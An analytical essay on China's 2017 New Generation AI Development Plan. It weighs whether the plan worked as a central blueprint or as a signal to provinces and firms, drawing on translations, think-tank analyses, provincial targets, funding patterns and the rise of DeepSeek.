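# China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan: blueprint or signal?

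## What the 2017 plan says

China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (often shortened to AIDP or NGAIDP in English) on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The State Council wanted China to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic AI theory by 2025, and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. It also set a target in yuan for the size of the AI industry at each date.

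Some readers see the 2017 plan as a blueprint, a central design that ministries, provinces and firms then carry out, which would make its targets a fair forecast of what China will do. Others see it as a signal, with which the State Council announced a priority and left local officials and firms to work out what to do about it. Both sides can quote the text, so it helps to know how firm the wording of each part is.

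### Issuer and addressees

The Chinese original, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), opens with a notice to the governments of all provinces, autonomous regions and centrally run municipalities, and to every ministry and agency directly under the State Council. The State Council orders them to implement the plan conscientiously. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) omits this line, but the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' translation, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), keeps it. The notice is not addressed to any company, so any obligation the document creates falls on officials. Both the absence of companies and the order to implement are normal for a State Council notice.

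The weight of that obligation depends on where a plan ranks and how much rank matters in practice. *The Chinese Science and Technology Planning Sub-System* (Xiao, Xu and Naughton, 2022) examines both for the national science and technology plan of 2016–2020. It places State Council plans at Level 1, provincial and ministerial plans at Level 2, and city plans at Level 3. Officials at the lower levels have to reproduce much of the content of higher-level plans, but in practice provinces had a great deal of freedom. Local plans differed from the national one in their priorities and targets, and localities often missed the targets they had chosen. Five provinces finished their plans before the national plan came out, with Fujian three months ahead.

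The 2017 plan belongs at Level 1 because of who issued it, but it contains no instruction for the provinces to write their own AI plans. Xiao and colleagues also describe a category of "priority special-purpose plans", which seem to come with more money from higher levels of government and a binding commitment to carry them out. The 2017 plan does not use that label anywhere.

The plan's Chinese title uses the word *guihua* for "plan", where earlier planners would have used *jihua*. Harris (2026) explains in *Plenums and Plans in China* that *guihua* has a broader, less specific sense of strategic guidance, and dates the same change in the name of the Five-Year Plan to 2006.

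### Where it came from

The central government already had an AI programme. In May 2016 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, signed a three-year AI plan under "Internet Plus", a State Council campaign to spread internet technology through other industries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published it in English as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The plan has nine projects, from smart homes to robots. Its goals for 2018 were international parity in overall technology and industry, and a market on the order of 100 billion yuan.

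Much of this went into the 2017 plan. The plan repeats almost unchanged a line on letting suitable neighbourhoods or cities run AI-based public security demonstrations. It also keeps the goal of parity, but moves the date from 2018 to 2020 without explaining why. That unexplained change is a reason for caution about treating the later dates as an engineering schedule.

Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, described how the plan was drafted at a press briefing on 21 July (State Council Information Office, 2017). In July 2016 the engineer Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies proposed a major national research programme on AI. The leadership quickly took up the idea and decided on both a research project and a wider plan. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), the NDRC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering wrote the draft under vice-premier Liu Yandong.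 Several hundred experts took part, mostly from the academies and universities, with some from companies. The State Council and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, both approved the text.

The plan began as a request from scientists for a research programme, and parts of it still look like one. It openly lists China's weaknesses, including basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and top talent, and its most detailed pages are about research.

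### The three stages

The targets come in three steps. The sums are minimums.

| By | Technology and standing | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law, ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications in step with the world's advanced level | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan | First version of a system of laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI safety |
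| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall; the world's primary AI innovation centre | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan | A more complete system of laws, ethical norms and policies |

At the exchange rate of the time, 1 trillion yuan was about 148 billion US dollars. The "core" industry is the narrower measure, and "related industries" covers business that AI is supposed to stimulate in other sectors. The plan does not define either one precisely or say which office would measure them, which makes the results harder to check. It also gives no reason for the proportions between the two. Between 2020 and 2025, the core industry has to grow less than threefold and the related industries fivefold.

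DigiChina's English translation words the 2020 figure for related industries as if those industries were driving AI, but in the State Council's Chinese text, AI drives them.

The better-known translation problem is the 2030 goal. The Chinese phrase is *shijie zhuyao rengong zhineng chuangxin zhongxin*, in which *zhuyao* means "main" or "major". Chinese has no articles, so the phrase leaves open whether there can be more than one such centre. DigiChina translates it as "the world's primary AI innovation center", and the Foundation for Law and International Affairs has "the major" centre. The government's own English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), has "a global innovation center", and the state news agency's report, Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), has "a major center". A claim to sole first place therefore rests more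 on the translators' "the" than on the original. The ambition to lead is in the original, though, which includes the term "world-leading".

The last column of the table gets less attention than the money, but the plan gives it two of the six sections in its chapter on supporting measures. Those sections call for work on civil and criminal liability, on privacy, and on a system for tracing decisions and holding people to account. Self-driving vehicles and service robots were to come first. The plan also proposes a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and supervision of both design and use. Its main concern is jobs in the near term and social ethics in the longer term. The 2025 assessment goal uses the word *anquan*, which covers both "safety" and "security". The two English translations choose different words for it, so each conveys only part of the meaning.

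### What the drafters tied down

The strongest phrase for the blueprint reading is weak evidence that the plan is a detailed design. Near the end, the State Council orders officials to implement the plan in the spirit of hammering nails and, in DigiChina's sound translation, to "carry out the blueprint to the end" (*yi zhang lantu gan daodi*, literally one blueprint worked through to the finish). Both images are stock phrases of Xi Jinping's officialdom, and *lantu* occurs nowhere else in the text. The blueprint phrase is an exhortation to persist.

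The organisational clauses are better evidence. The State Council put a leading small group on science and technology reform in charge of coordination. Ahrens (2013), in *China’s Industrial Policymaking Process*, explains that the State Council forms such groups to supervise and guide the ministries on highly important policies. The plan assigned MOST to run the research projects with other departments, and an office inside MOST to push the plan forward. It also called for an advisory committee.

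These bodies were set up. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), MOST was leading an implementation office with 15 other agencies within months. The essay cautions that MOST controlled most central research funding but was fairly small, and that the NDRC, with broad discretion to hand out grants, had at least as much influence. The office could coordinate other agencies, but the plan gave it no power to command them.

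The research programme is the most blueprint-like part of the plan, because it has a named project with a defined scope and a ministry responsible for it. The programme is called "1+N". The "1" is a new national megaproject on AI theory and general-purpose techniques, and the "N" is AI research within existing programmes in areas such as chips, brain science, quantum computing and smart manufacturing. At the July briefing, Li Meng said the leadership had added the "1" to a standing list of 15 national megaprojects for 2030, making it the sixteenth.

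The State Council also promised to break the plan into tasks, assign each to a responsible body with a schedule, and run annual and mid-term assessments, as one would expect of a plan meant to be enforced. But the clause does not require anyone to publish the assessments or set any consequence for missing a target, and the next sentence provides for "dynamic adjustment" of the plan as technology changes.

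### What they left open

Two of the plan's four basic principles are in tension. "Systems Layout" praises the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", while the next principle, "Market-Dominant", gives companies the main role in choosing technical routes and setting product standards for their industries. DigiChina's translation is unclear on this last point, but the Chinese original is clear. The government remains responsible for planning and guidance, policy support, safety, market regulation and ethical rules. Reading the plan as a blueprint implies that the central government decides what gets built, but this passage leaves much of that decision to firms.

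Li Meng was blunter at the briefing, telling reporters that the government would do the core, major and forward-looking work and let companies get on with the rest. His remark fits the plan well, which is definite about state research but mostly uses the words "encourage", "support" and "guide" for the government's role in industry.

The plan encourages nearly every kind of AI work. It lists eight areas of basic theory, eight key technologies and five kinds of platform. It also covers robots, virtual reality, quantum computing, finance, courts, elder care, smart fisheries, smart orchards and a social credit system built partly on blockchain. It does not rank the items within its lists. A provincial official could find support in them for almost any AI project the province already wanted, but very little guidance on which ones to drop.

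The plan names no responsible body for most of these tasks. According to its monitoring clause, later documents were to assign them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued one such document in December 2017, covering 2018 to 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes it as one of several documents fleshing out a more general, longer-term one, and notes that MIIT included some concrete metrics.

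Nor is there a budget. The State Council undertook to increase fiscal support, without a figure, and to make full use of money and facilities that already existed. Existing government investment funds could back AI projects that qualified. The official English summary reports that "a development fund for AI should be set up", which sounds like new state money, but in the Chinese the drafters encourage leading companies and industry alliances to set up commercially run funds themselves. (DigiChina, apparently misreading one character, has them establishing "bases".)

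Central money for the megaproject came through separate calls for proposals. The Ministry of Science and Technology offered about 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks in its 2020 call, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*. Even in this state-led part of the plan, applicants working on general-purpose techniques or applications had to raise at least two yuan elsewhere for each yuan of central funding, and those working on sensing and chips had to raise at least one.

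People close to the plan have described it as both a blueprint and a signal from the start. Li Meng called it a "guiding document" and, moments later, a "grand blueprint". Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania translated it for DigiChina, a project that publishes Chinese technology policy in English. Their introduction of 1 August 2017 calls the plan "aspirational" and a "top-level design blueprint" in the same sentence. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a set of analyses they published the same day, gives three separate views of what the plan meant.

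## Master plan or wish list: the first readings, 2017 to 2019

American technology and defence circles noticed the 2017 plan at once, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race with China to that year. The version they discussed was shorter and bolder than the State Council's text. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and head of a Pentagon advisory board, told a security conference that he had read China's strategy and found it "pretty simple". In his summary, China would catch up with the United States by 2020, surpass it by 2025, and dominate the AI industries by 2030.

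### The dates at face value

People soon mistook those dates for Schmidt's own forecast, as did the headline of Defense One's report on the speech, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*. The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he was summarising the plan, because he immediately added that the Chinese government had said this. When an audience member asked what he expected, he assumed that the American lead would last another five years and that China might catch up by the end of that period. That puts parity at about 2022, two years later than the date he had just given.

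Schmidt's line about 2020 is a fair summary of the plan. His line about 2025 is wrong, because the State Council aimed to lead the world by then only in some technologies and applications. The plan does aim for an overall lead by 2030, but "dominate the industries" is Schmidt's phrase. The plan's industrial targets are amounts in yuan, not shares of a world market.

Gregory Allen, an adjunct fellow at CNAS (a Washington think tank on national security), made the same mistake a month later in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*. He wrote that China had announced it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025, and he thought it would probably dominate unless American policy changed massively. His evidence was that Chinese programmers were winning international machine-learning contests, the search company Baidu was a leader in speech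 recognition, and Xi Jinping kept promoting the strategy. Beijing had announced no budget, so Allen compared the plan with China's 2014 semiconductor programme, which he said eventually received $150 billion over ten years. The comparison assumes the AI plan would receive money in the same way.

Schmidt and Allen were both trying to get Washington to act. Schmidt wanted a national AI strategy, more basic research and easier immigration for scientists, and Allen wanted funding on the scale of the space race. Their case for action was stronger if China was sure to carry out its plan than if the plan was only a wish list.

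Elsa Kania, a fellow at CNAS and one of the plan's translators, made a stronger case. Eight days after the release, she argued in *The Dual-Use Dilemma in China's New AI Plan* (Kania, 2017) that the plan showed a state-driven industrial policy distinct from America's, including in how government, companies and the military relate to one another. She pointed to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology and facilities between civilian and military users. That November, *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) added that China had structural advantages: national planning, likely state funding, a large pool of potential talent and huge amounts of data.

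She also kept track of what officials did next. In The Diplomat's *China’s AI Agenda Advances* (2018), Kania listed the steps of the first six months or so:

- In August 2017 the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, issued guidelines for urgent AI projects with millions in new money.
- In October the NDRC announced an AI megaproject of its own, covering chips, cloud services and open-source platforms.
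- In November MOST opened the plan's promotion office. The bodies involved included two arms of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and the office for military-civil fusion.
- The government gave four companies, the "national team", a field each. Baidu got self-driving vehicles, Alibaba's cloud business smart cities, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek voice technology.

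She called all this a "whole-of-government endeavor" in *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (CNAS, 2017). A plan that nobody meant to carry out is unlikely to have led to so much activity so quickly. But most items on her list are programmes started by central agencies, so they are weak evidence that provinces and firms would do as the plan asked. The NDRC's separate megaproject is also evidence against a single design.

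Kania did not fully accept the blueprint reading. She thought the first push for a national strategy "may very well have come from the private sector". In 2015 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had proposed a state-funded "China Brain" programme to a national political advisory body, and had asked the government to support capable companies in building open AI platforms. The 2017 plan looks much like that proposal. The resemblance was Kania's only evidence, but the timing supports her case. Li made his proposal before Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, which she and Allen both treat as the shock that stirred China's leaders.

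The qualifications were often left out. According to *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020), a 2019 report for the US Congress stated that most analysts saw a "unified, whole-of-government effort" that gave China a distinct advantage.

Allen's views had become more complicated by then. He based CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) on four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and on meetings with officials, military researchers and executives. Parts of the report support the blueprint reading. He put the 2017 plan at the core of China's AI strategy, along with Made in China 2025, a 2015 plan to upgrade manufacturing and reduce dependence on foreign technology. He judged government spending to be "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars", though Beijing does not publish the total.

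Other parts of Allen's account suggest the plan was less of a master plan. He wrote that regional governments were primarily responsible for implementation, and the only commitments he listed under the two plans were regional, with at least two governments pledging 100 billion yuan each. He also cited a Tsinghua University analysis of policy documents, which found that the most important policy behind regional AI policies was Made in China 2025, not the 2017 plan. SenseTime, a computer-vision company, had joined the original four official "AI Champions". The benefits its executives described to Allen were favours rather than production orders: a privileged role in setting technical standards and confidence that state-owned firms would not be sent to compete with them.

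His 2019 position is therefore that Beijing sets the goals and means them, while provinces and private companies do much of the work. He also wrote that by mid-2018 China's leadership already considered the 2020 goal of joining the "first echelon" achieved, but this claim needs care because his evidence was a Tsinghua professor's briefing on a university study.

### The plan as a message to officials

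The reading of the plan as a signal is just as old. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden, wrote in the analyses he and his colleagues published with their translation that the plan was "not a moonshot". Putting a person on the Moon and bringing them back was a simple, clear objective, whereas the plan reminded him of a "Santa's list" that gave little idea of how to get anything on it except by spending money. He thought some passages were there only to placate people in a bureaucracy that works by consensus. On that view, not every item in the plan should be read as an intention.

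Creemers objected to treating the list as a design, but he also warned against dismissing the plan as paperwork. He argued that drafting such a document uses up political capital and that considerable resources would follow.

Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, writing in the same set, argued that the plan served the interests of MOST, a "waning" ministry that had tied AI to nearly every other notable science programme to stay relevant. They doubted that officials would lead the technology's development, since private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They expected China to be among the world leaders in several AI applications by 2030, but thought a government plan might not be the reason.

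Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, an August 2017 post for the Council on Foreign Relations, came closest to calling the plan a signal. He explained that the central government often issues plans to tell ministry and local officials the leadership's priorities, and that this one offered few concrete steps. But he acknowledged that the officials probably knew already, since Shanghai, Tianjin and several ministries had AI policies in place and the big internet companies were investing heavily. His explanation for the plan was again that MOST was reasserting itself against other ministries and the national academies. He worried that its new office would add a layer of bureaucracy.

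Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offers a way round Laskai's difficulty. Ding agreed that the plan started very little. Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out. But the State Council made an existing priority formal and unmistakable. Officials asking for money are in a stronger position when they can cite a State Council document than when they only suspect that AI is in favour.

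One of the myths Ding wanted to correct was that China's approach to AI was "top-down and monolithic". He accepted that the central government plays an important guiding role, but saw agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments each pursuing their own interests. Some of his evidence fits either reading. MIIT brought together 30 top companies to develop the indicators for its 2018–2020 action plan. Ding took this as a sign of strong government guidance, but it also means that companies helped to write the targets.

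Ding also built an index of each country's share of the world's AI capabilities, using rough measures of hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 and the United States 33. He called the index a first cut, but a gap that size makes the 2020 date in Schmidt's summary look unlikely.

### How a wish list could work

None of this explained how a vague document could change what people do. Matt Sheehan set out a mechanism in *How China’s Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), written for MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank on China.

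He began with China's high-speed railways, a comparison he thought was misleading people. Over a decade, the central government spent around $360 billion on 13,670 miles of track. Central officials planned the network, and state-owned enterprises largely built it. Beijing also set an ambitious goal for AI, but private companies and, to a lesser extent, universities would have to do the inventing. And AI, unlike a railway, has too many uses for a central planner to specify.

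Sheehan thought the plan's section on strategic objectives, which contains the headline goal and runs to 530 words in English, was too abstract to guide a mayor or governor. The section on tasks runs to 6,704 words and names hundreds of things the government would like to have, from maritime robots to smart parcel sorting, and officials are free to choose among them. Sheehan called this section a "wish list" and thought it mattered more than the objectives.

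Local officials choose items from the list to earn promotion. The Communist Party evaluates them and decides who moves up, and the State Council's endorsement made AI a new way to stand out. Ambitious officials would therefore look for items on the list that they could deliver locally, then use the tools they control: subsidies, government purchases and demonstration projects. Companies gain customers, money and data, new start-ups follow, and enough local projects might make China a leader in AI.

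His examples include a police bureau in Beijing's Changping district that spent 2.75 million yuan on software to track people on security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered each firm that moved there 5 million yuan in research subsidies. A university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI.

Sheehan's argument is weakest on promotion. He acknowledged that the criteria for evaluating officials are not public, and his examples show that officials spent money but not that they were promoted for it. The examples also don't show what those officials would have done without the plan, since a police bureau may want tracking software regardless of what the State Council says. The mechanism is plausible and fits what is known of Chinese local government, but in 2018 it was an inference.

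Sheehan treated the drive for Chinese AI chips and the military directives as exceptions, describing both as "far more top-down", with abundant funding and set specifications. He included MOST's choice of a national team too, though he thought the title mostly recognised companies that were already ahead. He expected local efforts to dwarf all of these. He also expected waste and corruption, probably in the tens of billions of dollars, and thought the approach better suited to expanding an industry than to producing scientific breakthroughs. MacroPolo's *The Plan*, an undated project page, reported that local projects had concentrated on applications rather than fundamental research.

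Sheehan's 2025 paper, *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, renamed the mechanism "call-and-response" and gave private investors a larger part in it. He wrote that subsidies help, but the best start-ups tend to avoid entanglement with government, and the rush of private capital into a sector the leadership had endorsed mattered more. Having watched it happen, he believed the 2017 plan had a real effect, but he granted that nobody can fully separate that effect from the industry's existing momentum.

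By October 2019, specialists who read the plan as a signal agreed on what that meant. *AI Politics Is Local*, Thomas Lehmann's article for DigiChina, said that State Council plans typically set a general direction and leave ministries and local governments to work out the concrete measures.

### Where the readings part

The two readings overlap more than their supporters suggest. Both are compatible with a surge of projects after July 2017 and with waste. They differ over who acts first, who pays, which firms succeed and what happens when China misses a target.

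If the plan is a blueprint, ministries should act first, then provinces with plans that copy the national tasks, and then firms. If it is a signal, many provinces and firms should have been active before July 2017, and the projects that came afterwards should vary with local interests. Counting the provincial AI plans issued after that date cannot decide between the two readings. The dates of earlier plans and how closely later ones match the national text are more useful evidence. Officials may also have merely relabeled work they were already doing, which would count against both readings.

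A blueprint also needs a central budget big enough for its tasks. If the plan is a signal, most of the money comes from local governments, their investment funds and private investors, so spending should rise and fall with local finances and market confidence, regardless of the plan's dates. Chips are a poor test because Sheehan already counts them as top-down, so heavy central spending on them would not be evidence against him.

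If the plan was a blueprint, the national champions should have an advantage in their assigned fields, but if it was a signal, firms that no ministry picked could do just as well. Success for Baidu or Tencent would be weak evidence for either reading, because both were strong before they were named champions. It would be more informative if a champion failed in its own field or an outsider overtook the champions.

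If the plan is a blueprint, someone should have to answer for a missed target, and Beijing should move money or revise the schedule. If it is a signal, a miss can pass with little notice once the target has prompted officials and investors to act, which was its purpose. A target that China meets is harder to interpret, because a fast-growing market could reach the same figure without any plan.

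## What provinces, firms and Beijing did, 2017 to 2026

Many provinces had AI plans before the State Council did, and Zeng argues that the 2017 plan raised existing local initiatives to the national level. Zeng cites a count by the Chinese company Yiou, which found that ten provinces issued 11 AI plans in 2015 and seven issued another nine in 2016. In total, 14 provinces issued these 20 plans, and all 14 issued more after July 2017. Zeng thinks some of the later plans were old ones under a new name, which let local governments seek central support for work they were already doing.

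The count is strong evidence that provincial AI planning did not begin with the State Council's plan of July 2017, but weaker evidence that the provinces acted on their own. Zeng's main example, a Guangdong plan of February 2016, was about intelligent manufacturing, so the count seems to use a broad definition of AI. The central government had also launched Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus in 2015, and provinces writing plans in 2016 may have been responding to those. But Zeng dates the earliest provincial plans to 2009, well before either program.

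### How the provinces responded

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, collected 580 provincial policy documents from 2017 to 2022 with "artificial intelligence" in the title. They also looked for long-term provincial plans that cite the 2017 plan. Jiangxi issued one about six weeks after the national plan, 17 provinces had one by the end of 2019, and the city of Beijing issued its own in May 2023. (The paper's text and table differ on some dates and on which province was first.) Seven provinces, including Hebei and Xinjiang, still had none in May 2023. The national plan did not require provinces to have one, and these seven evidently felt little pressure to issue one.

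Khanal and colleagues used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small samples, to see which provinces moved fast. They scored each province from 0 to 1 on four conditions: the strength of its AI companies, its AI research, its income per person, and its political weight in the Party's Central Committee. They found one combination associated with an early plan, which was strong companies and political weight but weaker research. Only Anhui, Fujian, Guangdong and Shandong fit it. This result is weak evidence because their dates for Anhui are inconsistent and Guangdong comes 13th of 24 in their table of delays.

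In the same table, provinces with more capacity generally took longer to issue a plan. Guizhou and Jiangxi, both fairly poor, have the shortest delays, and the city of Beijing has the longest. Khanal and colleagues suggest that richer provinces spent the time fitting the national plan to their own needs, and point to earlier research in which poorer provinces tended to copy central policy. Beijing's delay also suggests that the date of a plan is a poor measure of obedience. The city had nearly 30% of the country's AI companies, and in February 2019 it opened the first national pilot zone for AI. Its Party secretary, Cai Qi, was close to Xi Jinping and may not have needed a quick plan to prove his loyalty.

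The content of the provincial plans is better evidence than their timing. The State Council's 2017 plan used terms for international competition 14 times, "national security" 8 times and "defence" 11 times. All the provincial plans combined used them 11, 4 and 14 times respectively. Most of the provincial mentions of defence come from provinces with large military industries, such as Shaanxi and Sichuan. Some of the difference means little, because provinces don't conduct foreign policy. Provinces worried instead about competing with each other. Anhui, for example, gave as a main reason for its plan that other provinces already had one.

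Provinces also adapted the plan to their own geography. Guangxi, a poor region on the border with Vietnam, set out to become a base for AI aimed at Southeast Asia, and held a China-ASEAN AI summit in 2019. Gansu offered e-commerce services to Central Asia. The State Council wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, but most provinces wrote about applications and companies. *Beyond the AI Cold War*, from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, also links policy to local conditions, arguing that California and Guangdong have similar AI policies because they have similar resources, and that the same is true of Montana and Qinghai.

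### Targets that add up to too much

Many provinces set their own targets for the size of the AI industry. Their total is far above the State Council's target for 2020.

| Billion yuan | National target | Provincial sum, Zeng | Provincial sum, Khanal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core industry, 2020 | 150 | 344 (11 provinces) | 432 (13 provinces) |
| Related industries, 2020 | 1,000 | 2,000 (10 provinces) | 1,958 (14 provinces) |
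| Core industry, 2025 | 400 | not given | 704 (8 provinces) |
| Related industries, 2025 | 5,000 | not given | 4,670 (8 provinces) |

Shanghai and Sichuan alone would have met the national core target for 2020. The larger sum is partly an estimate, because several provinces set targets for other years and Khanal and colleagues used growth rates to calculate the 2020 and 2025 figures. One of these estimates is 112 billion yuan for the city of Beijing, for which Zeng gives 50 billion. Ding reached a third total, 429 billion yuan, in a later essay for the British foundation Nesta. All three totals are more than double the national target.

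The only apparent shortfall is in related industries for 2025, but eight provinces had already promised 93% of a target meant for all 31, so it is not a sign of modesty.

Targets in China tend to grow as they pass down the hierarchy, even when every official is trying to please the one above, so the overshoot does not prove that provinces did as they liked. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studied this pattern in economic growth targets. In the five-year plans it examined, from 1986 onward, provincial targets were typically 10% to 30% above the national one, and city targets were higher still.

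In their explanation, *k* officials of equal rank compete for one promotion. Each official's chance is his score divided by the sum of all the scores, and the score rises with local growth. A higher target from above makes the score more sensitive to growth, so officials work harder. If the target is too high, some give up because the chance of promotion is no longer worth the effort. The superior's best target is the one at which 1% more growth raises the score by 2*k*/(*k* − 1) percent. That is about 2.07% in a contest among 31 provinces and 2.22% in a contest among ten cities. Officials have better odds in a smaller contest, so their superior can demand more of them, and targets rise at each lower level of government.

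Two patterns in the data fit the model. Provinces with more cities set lower growth targets. After Xi said in 2014 that growth would matter less in judging officials, the share of provinces aiming above the national target fell from 100% in 2012 to 84% in 2016.

Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Taming Cycles*, found that when a province falls one percentage point short of its growth target, infrastructure investment there rises by about 0.4% of GDP. They estimate that over-optimistic targets added 14% of GDP to local government debt between 2011 and 2019.

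Pressure from above probably explains some of the overshoot in AI targets, but not all of it. An effect of 10% to 30% is small beside targets that add up to more than twice the national figure, though this is a loose comparison between a growth rate and a sum of money. It is also unclear whether anyone judged officials on AI output. Li and colleagues considered two other motives, advertising for support and showing loyalty, which fitted the growth data less well but seem plausible for AI. Officials could easily announce a big AI target and, because the industry was vaguely defined, claim success later. Sichuan's core target for 2020 equalled the city of Beijing's in Zeng's figures, though by Ding's count Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI companies.

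The provincial figures do not look like shares of a national total. A planner who needed 150 billion yuan would have assigned each province a share.

### Who paid

Local governments paid for most public science and technology even before the plan. Their share of that spending rose from 48% in 2007–2011 to 59% in 2015–2016, according to Ding. Allen's 2019 estimate of AI spending rested heavily on regional pledges, which are a poor guide to actual spending. Ding gives the example of a $15 billion AI fund in Tianjin, which American commentators compared with the US government's annual AI research budget. The Tianjin figure was not annual, mainly for research, or from the central government, and the money had not been paid out.

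Much of the public money went through government venture funds. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace this system to 2005. Governments set up an average of 238 such funds a year between 2013 and 2018. They argue that the 2017 plan turned existing funds towards AI and that, because the funds were spread across the country, money could reach inland areas that private investors avoided. The plan therefore had a real effect on investment without a new central budget.

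Private investment rose and fell on a different schedule from the plan's. China's share of the world's investment in AI start-ups jumped from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, but the plan came out only halfway through that year. Total financing for the Chinese industry then fell from 148 billion yuan in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019, Zeng reports, and 336 technology start-ups closed. A central budget tied to the plan's targets would have been rising in 2019, a year before the 2020 deadline.

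Some of the local money was wasted. Zeng cites a Deloitte report that said 90% "or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake, and that some used the label to collect subsidies. That range is too loose to be a reliable measurement, but the claim fits the incentives, since officials wanted AI companies and had no agreed test for what counted as one.

### The national team and DeepSeek

The fields that the government assigned to its national team did not include large language models. These programs, the kind behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surprised Chinese officials and companies. Baidu had released a chatbot by March 2023, but only to invited users.

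Official favour did not protect the team from regulators either. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices during a crackdown on technology companies that Singer and Sheehan date from 2020 to late 2022. The fine is hard to reconcile with a fixed government plan to build up Alibaba.

DeepSeek, a little-known start-up in Hangzhou connected to the hedge fund High-Flyer, restored Chinese leaders' confidence. Its R1 model put a Chinese company at the international frontier in early 2025. DeepSeek was not on the national team, and nobody had assigned it a field. Its success therefore favours reading the plan as a signal rather than a blueprint, but only if that signal contributed to the success.

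The Diplomat's *Should Beijing Get Credit for Incubating DeepSeek* (2025) gives much of the credit for DeepSeek to local governments, which subsidise start-ups and recruit talent. It treats waste as acceptable because one outlier like DeepSeek can make up for many failures, but that argument is very hard to disprove. Hangzhou did have such policies. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* describes a city programme for technology start-ups called Project Eagle, and rent relief for digital content companies in one district. But Project Eagle began in 2010, seven years before the State Council's plan, and general support for start-ups doesn't show that DeepSeek, which had a hedge fund behind it, needed any help.

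The state took a close interest in DeepSeek once it had succeeded. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began screening the company's investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports.

The planners named the research field behind language models, as they named nearly every other AI field, but did not single it out. Their lists of technologies include natural language understanding and "data-driven general artificial intelligence" models and theory. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, reads the second entry as an early commitment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. That is a lot to infer from one item in a very long list. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", as the writer Johanna Costigan notes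 in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments. According to Singer and Sheehan, leaders in 2017 thought of AI mostly as a set of applications such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, and did not yet see the promise of generative models.

### A tighter grip since 2022?

Most of this evidence comes from the plan's early years, and several writers think the central government has since taken more control. Before that, AI policy fitted the theory of fragmented authoritarianism, in which Chinese policy emerges from bargaining among ministries and levels of government, even under one-party rule. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that this arrangement worked while China could buy what it needed abroad. Once the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, he argues, local subsidies could not make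 up for the lost supply, and the central government stepped in. He describes a hybrid system, with central control over strategic technologies such as chips and local competition where growth and markets matter more.

The hybrid is plausible, but Bartley's dates don't fit it well. He puts the change in 2022 and cites two central documents that promise more coordination, one on data centres from July 2021 and one on uses for AI from August 2022. The main American chip controls came after both, in October 2022. His chip example doesn't fit well either. China aimed to meet 70% of its own chip needs by 2025, and estimates for 2024 put the share at about 30%. Bartley partly blames local governments for putting growth ahead of national goals. But chips were already the most centrally directed part of the programme, so the shortfall also shows that centrally directed efforts can fall far short of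 their targets.

Singer and Sheehan describe almost the opposite trend after 2022. With the economy weak and ChatGPT ahead of Chinese rivals, the government loosened its hold on AI companies. In April 2023 the internet regulator drafted a rule that would have made companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected, Baidu and others lobbied, and the final version that July was softer. Neither account supports a single trend towards central control. They can both be right, because Bartley writes mainly about chips and computing power, and Singer and Sheehan about the regulation of companies.

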